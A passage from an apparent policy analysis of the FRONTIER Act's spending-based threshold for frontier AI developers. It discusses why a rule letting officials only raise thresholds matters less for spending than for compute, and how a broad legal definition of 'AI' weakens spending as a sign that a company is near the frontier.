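Both changes bring more companies under the law, so the threshold should rise to compensate. The FRONTIER Act's rule that officials may only raise thresholds therefore does much less harm to a spending threshold than to a compute threshold. It would become a problem if leading developers could do the same research for less money, for example by having AI systems do most of it, because the spending threshold would then need to fall.

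The meaning of "AI" can also change over time. The FRONTIER Act borrows its definition from a 2020 law that covers machine-based systems making predictions, recommendations or decisions. Under that definition, spending on fraud detection or ad ranking counts in full. As companies build AI into more of their ordinary software, a billion dollars of AI spending will be a weaker sign that a company is near the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording is narrower, because it counts only research aimed at broad, human-like abilities. But someone would have to judge each company's aims, and many companies that adapt general models for their own use could arguably meet that description.
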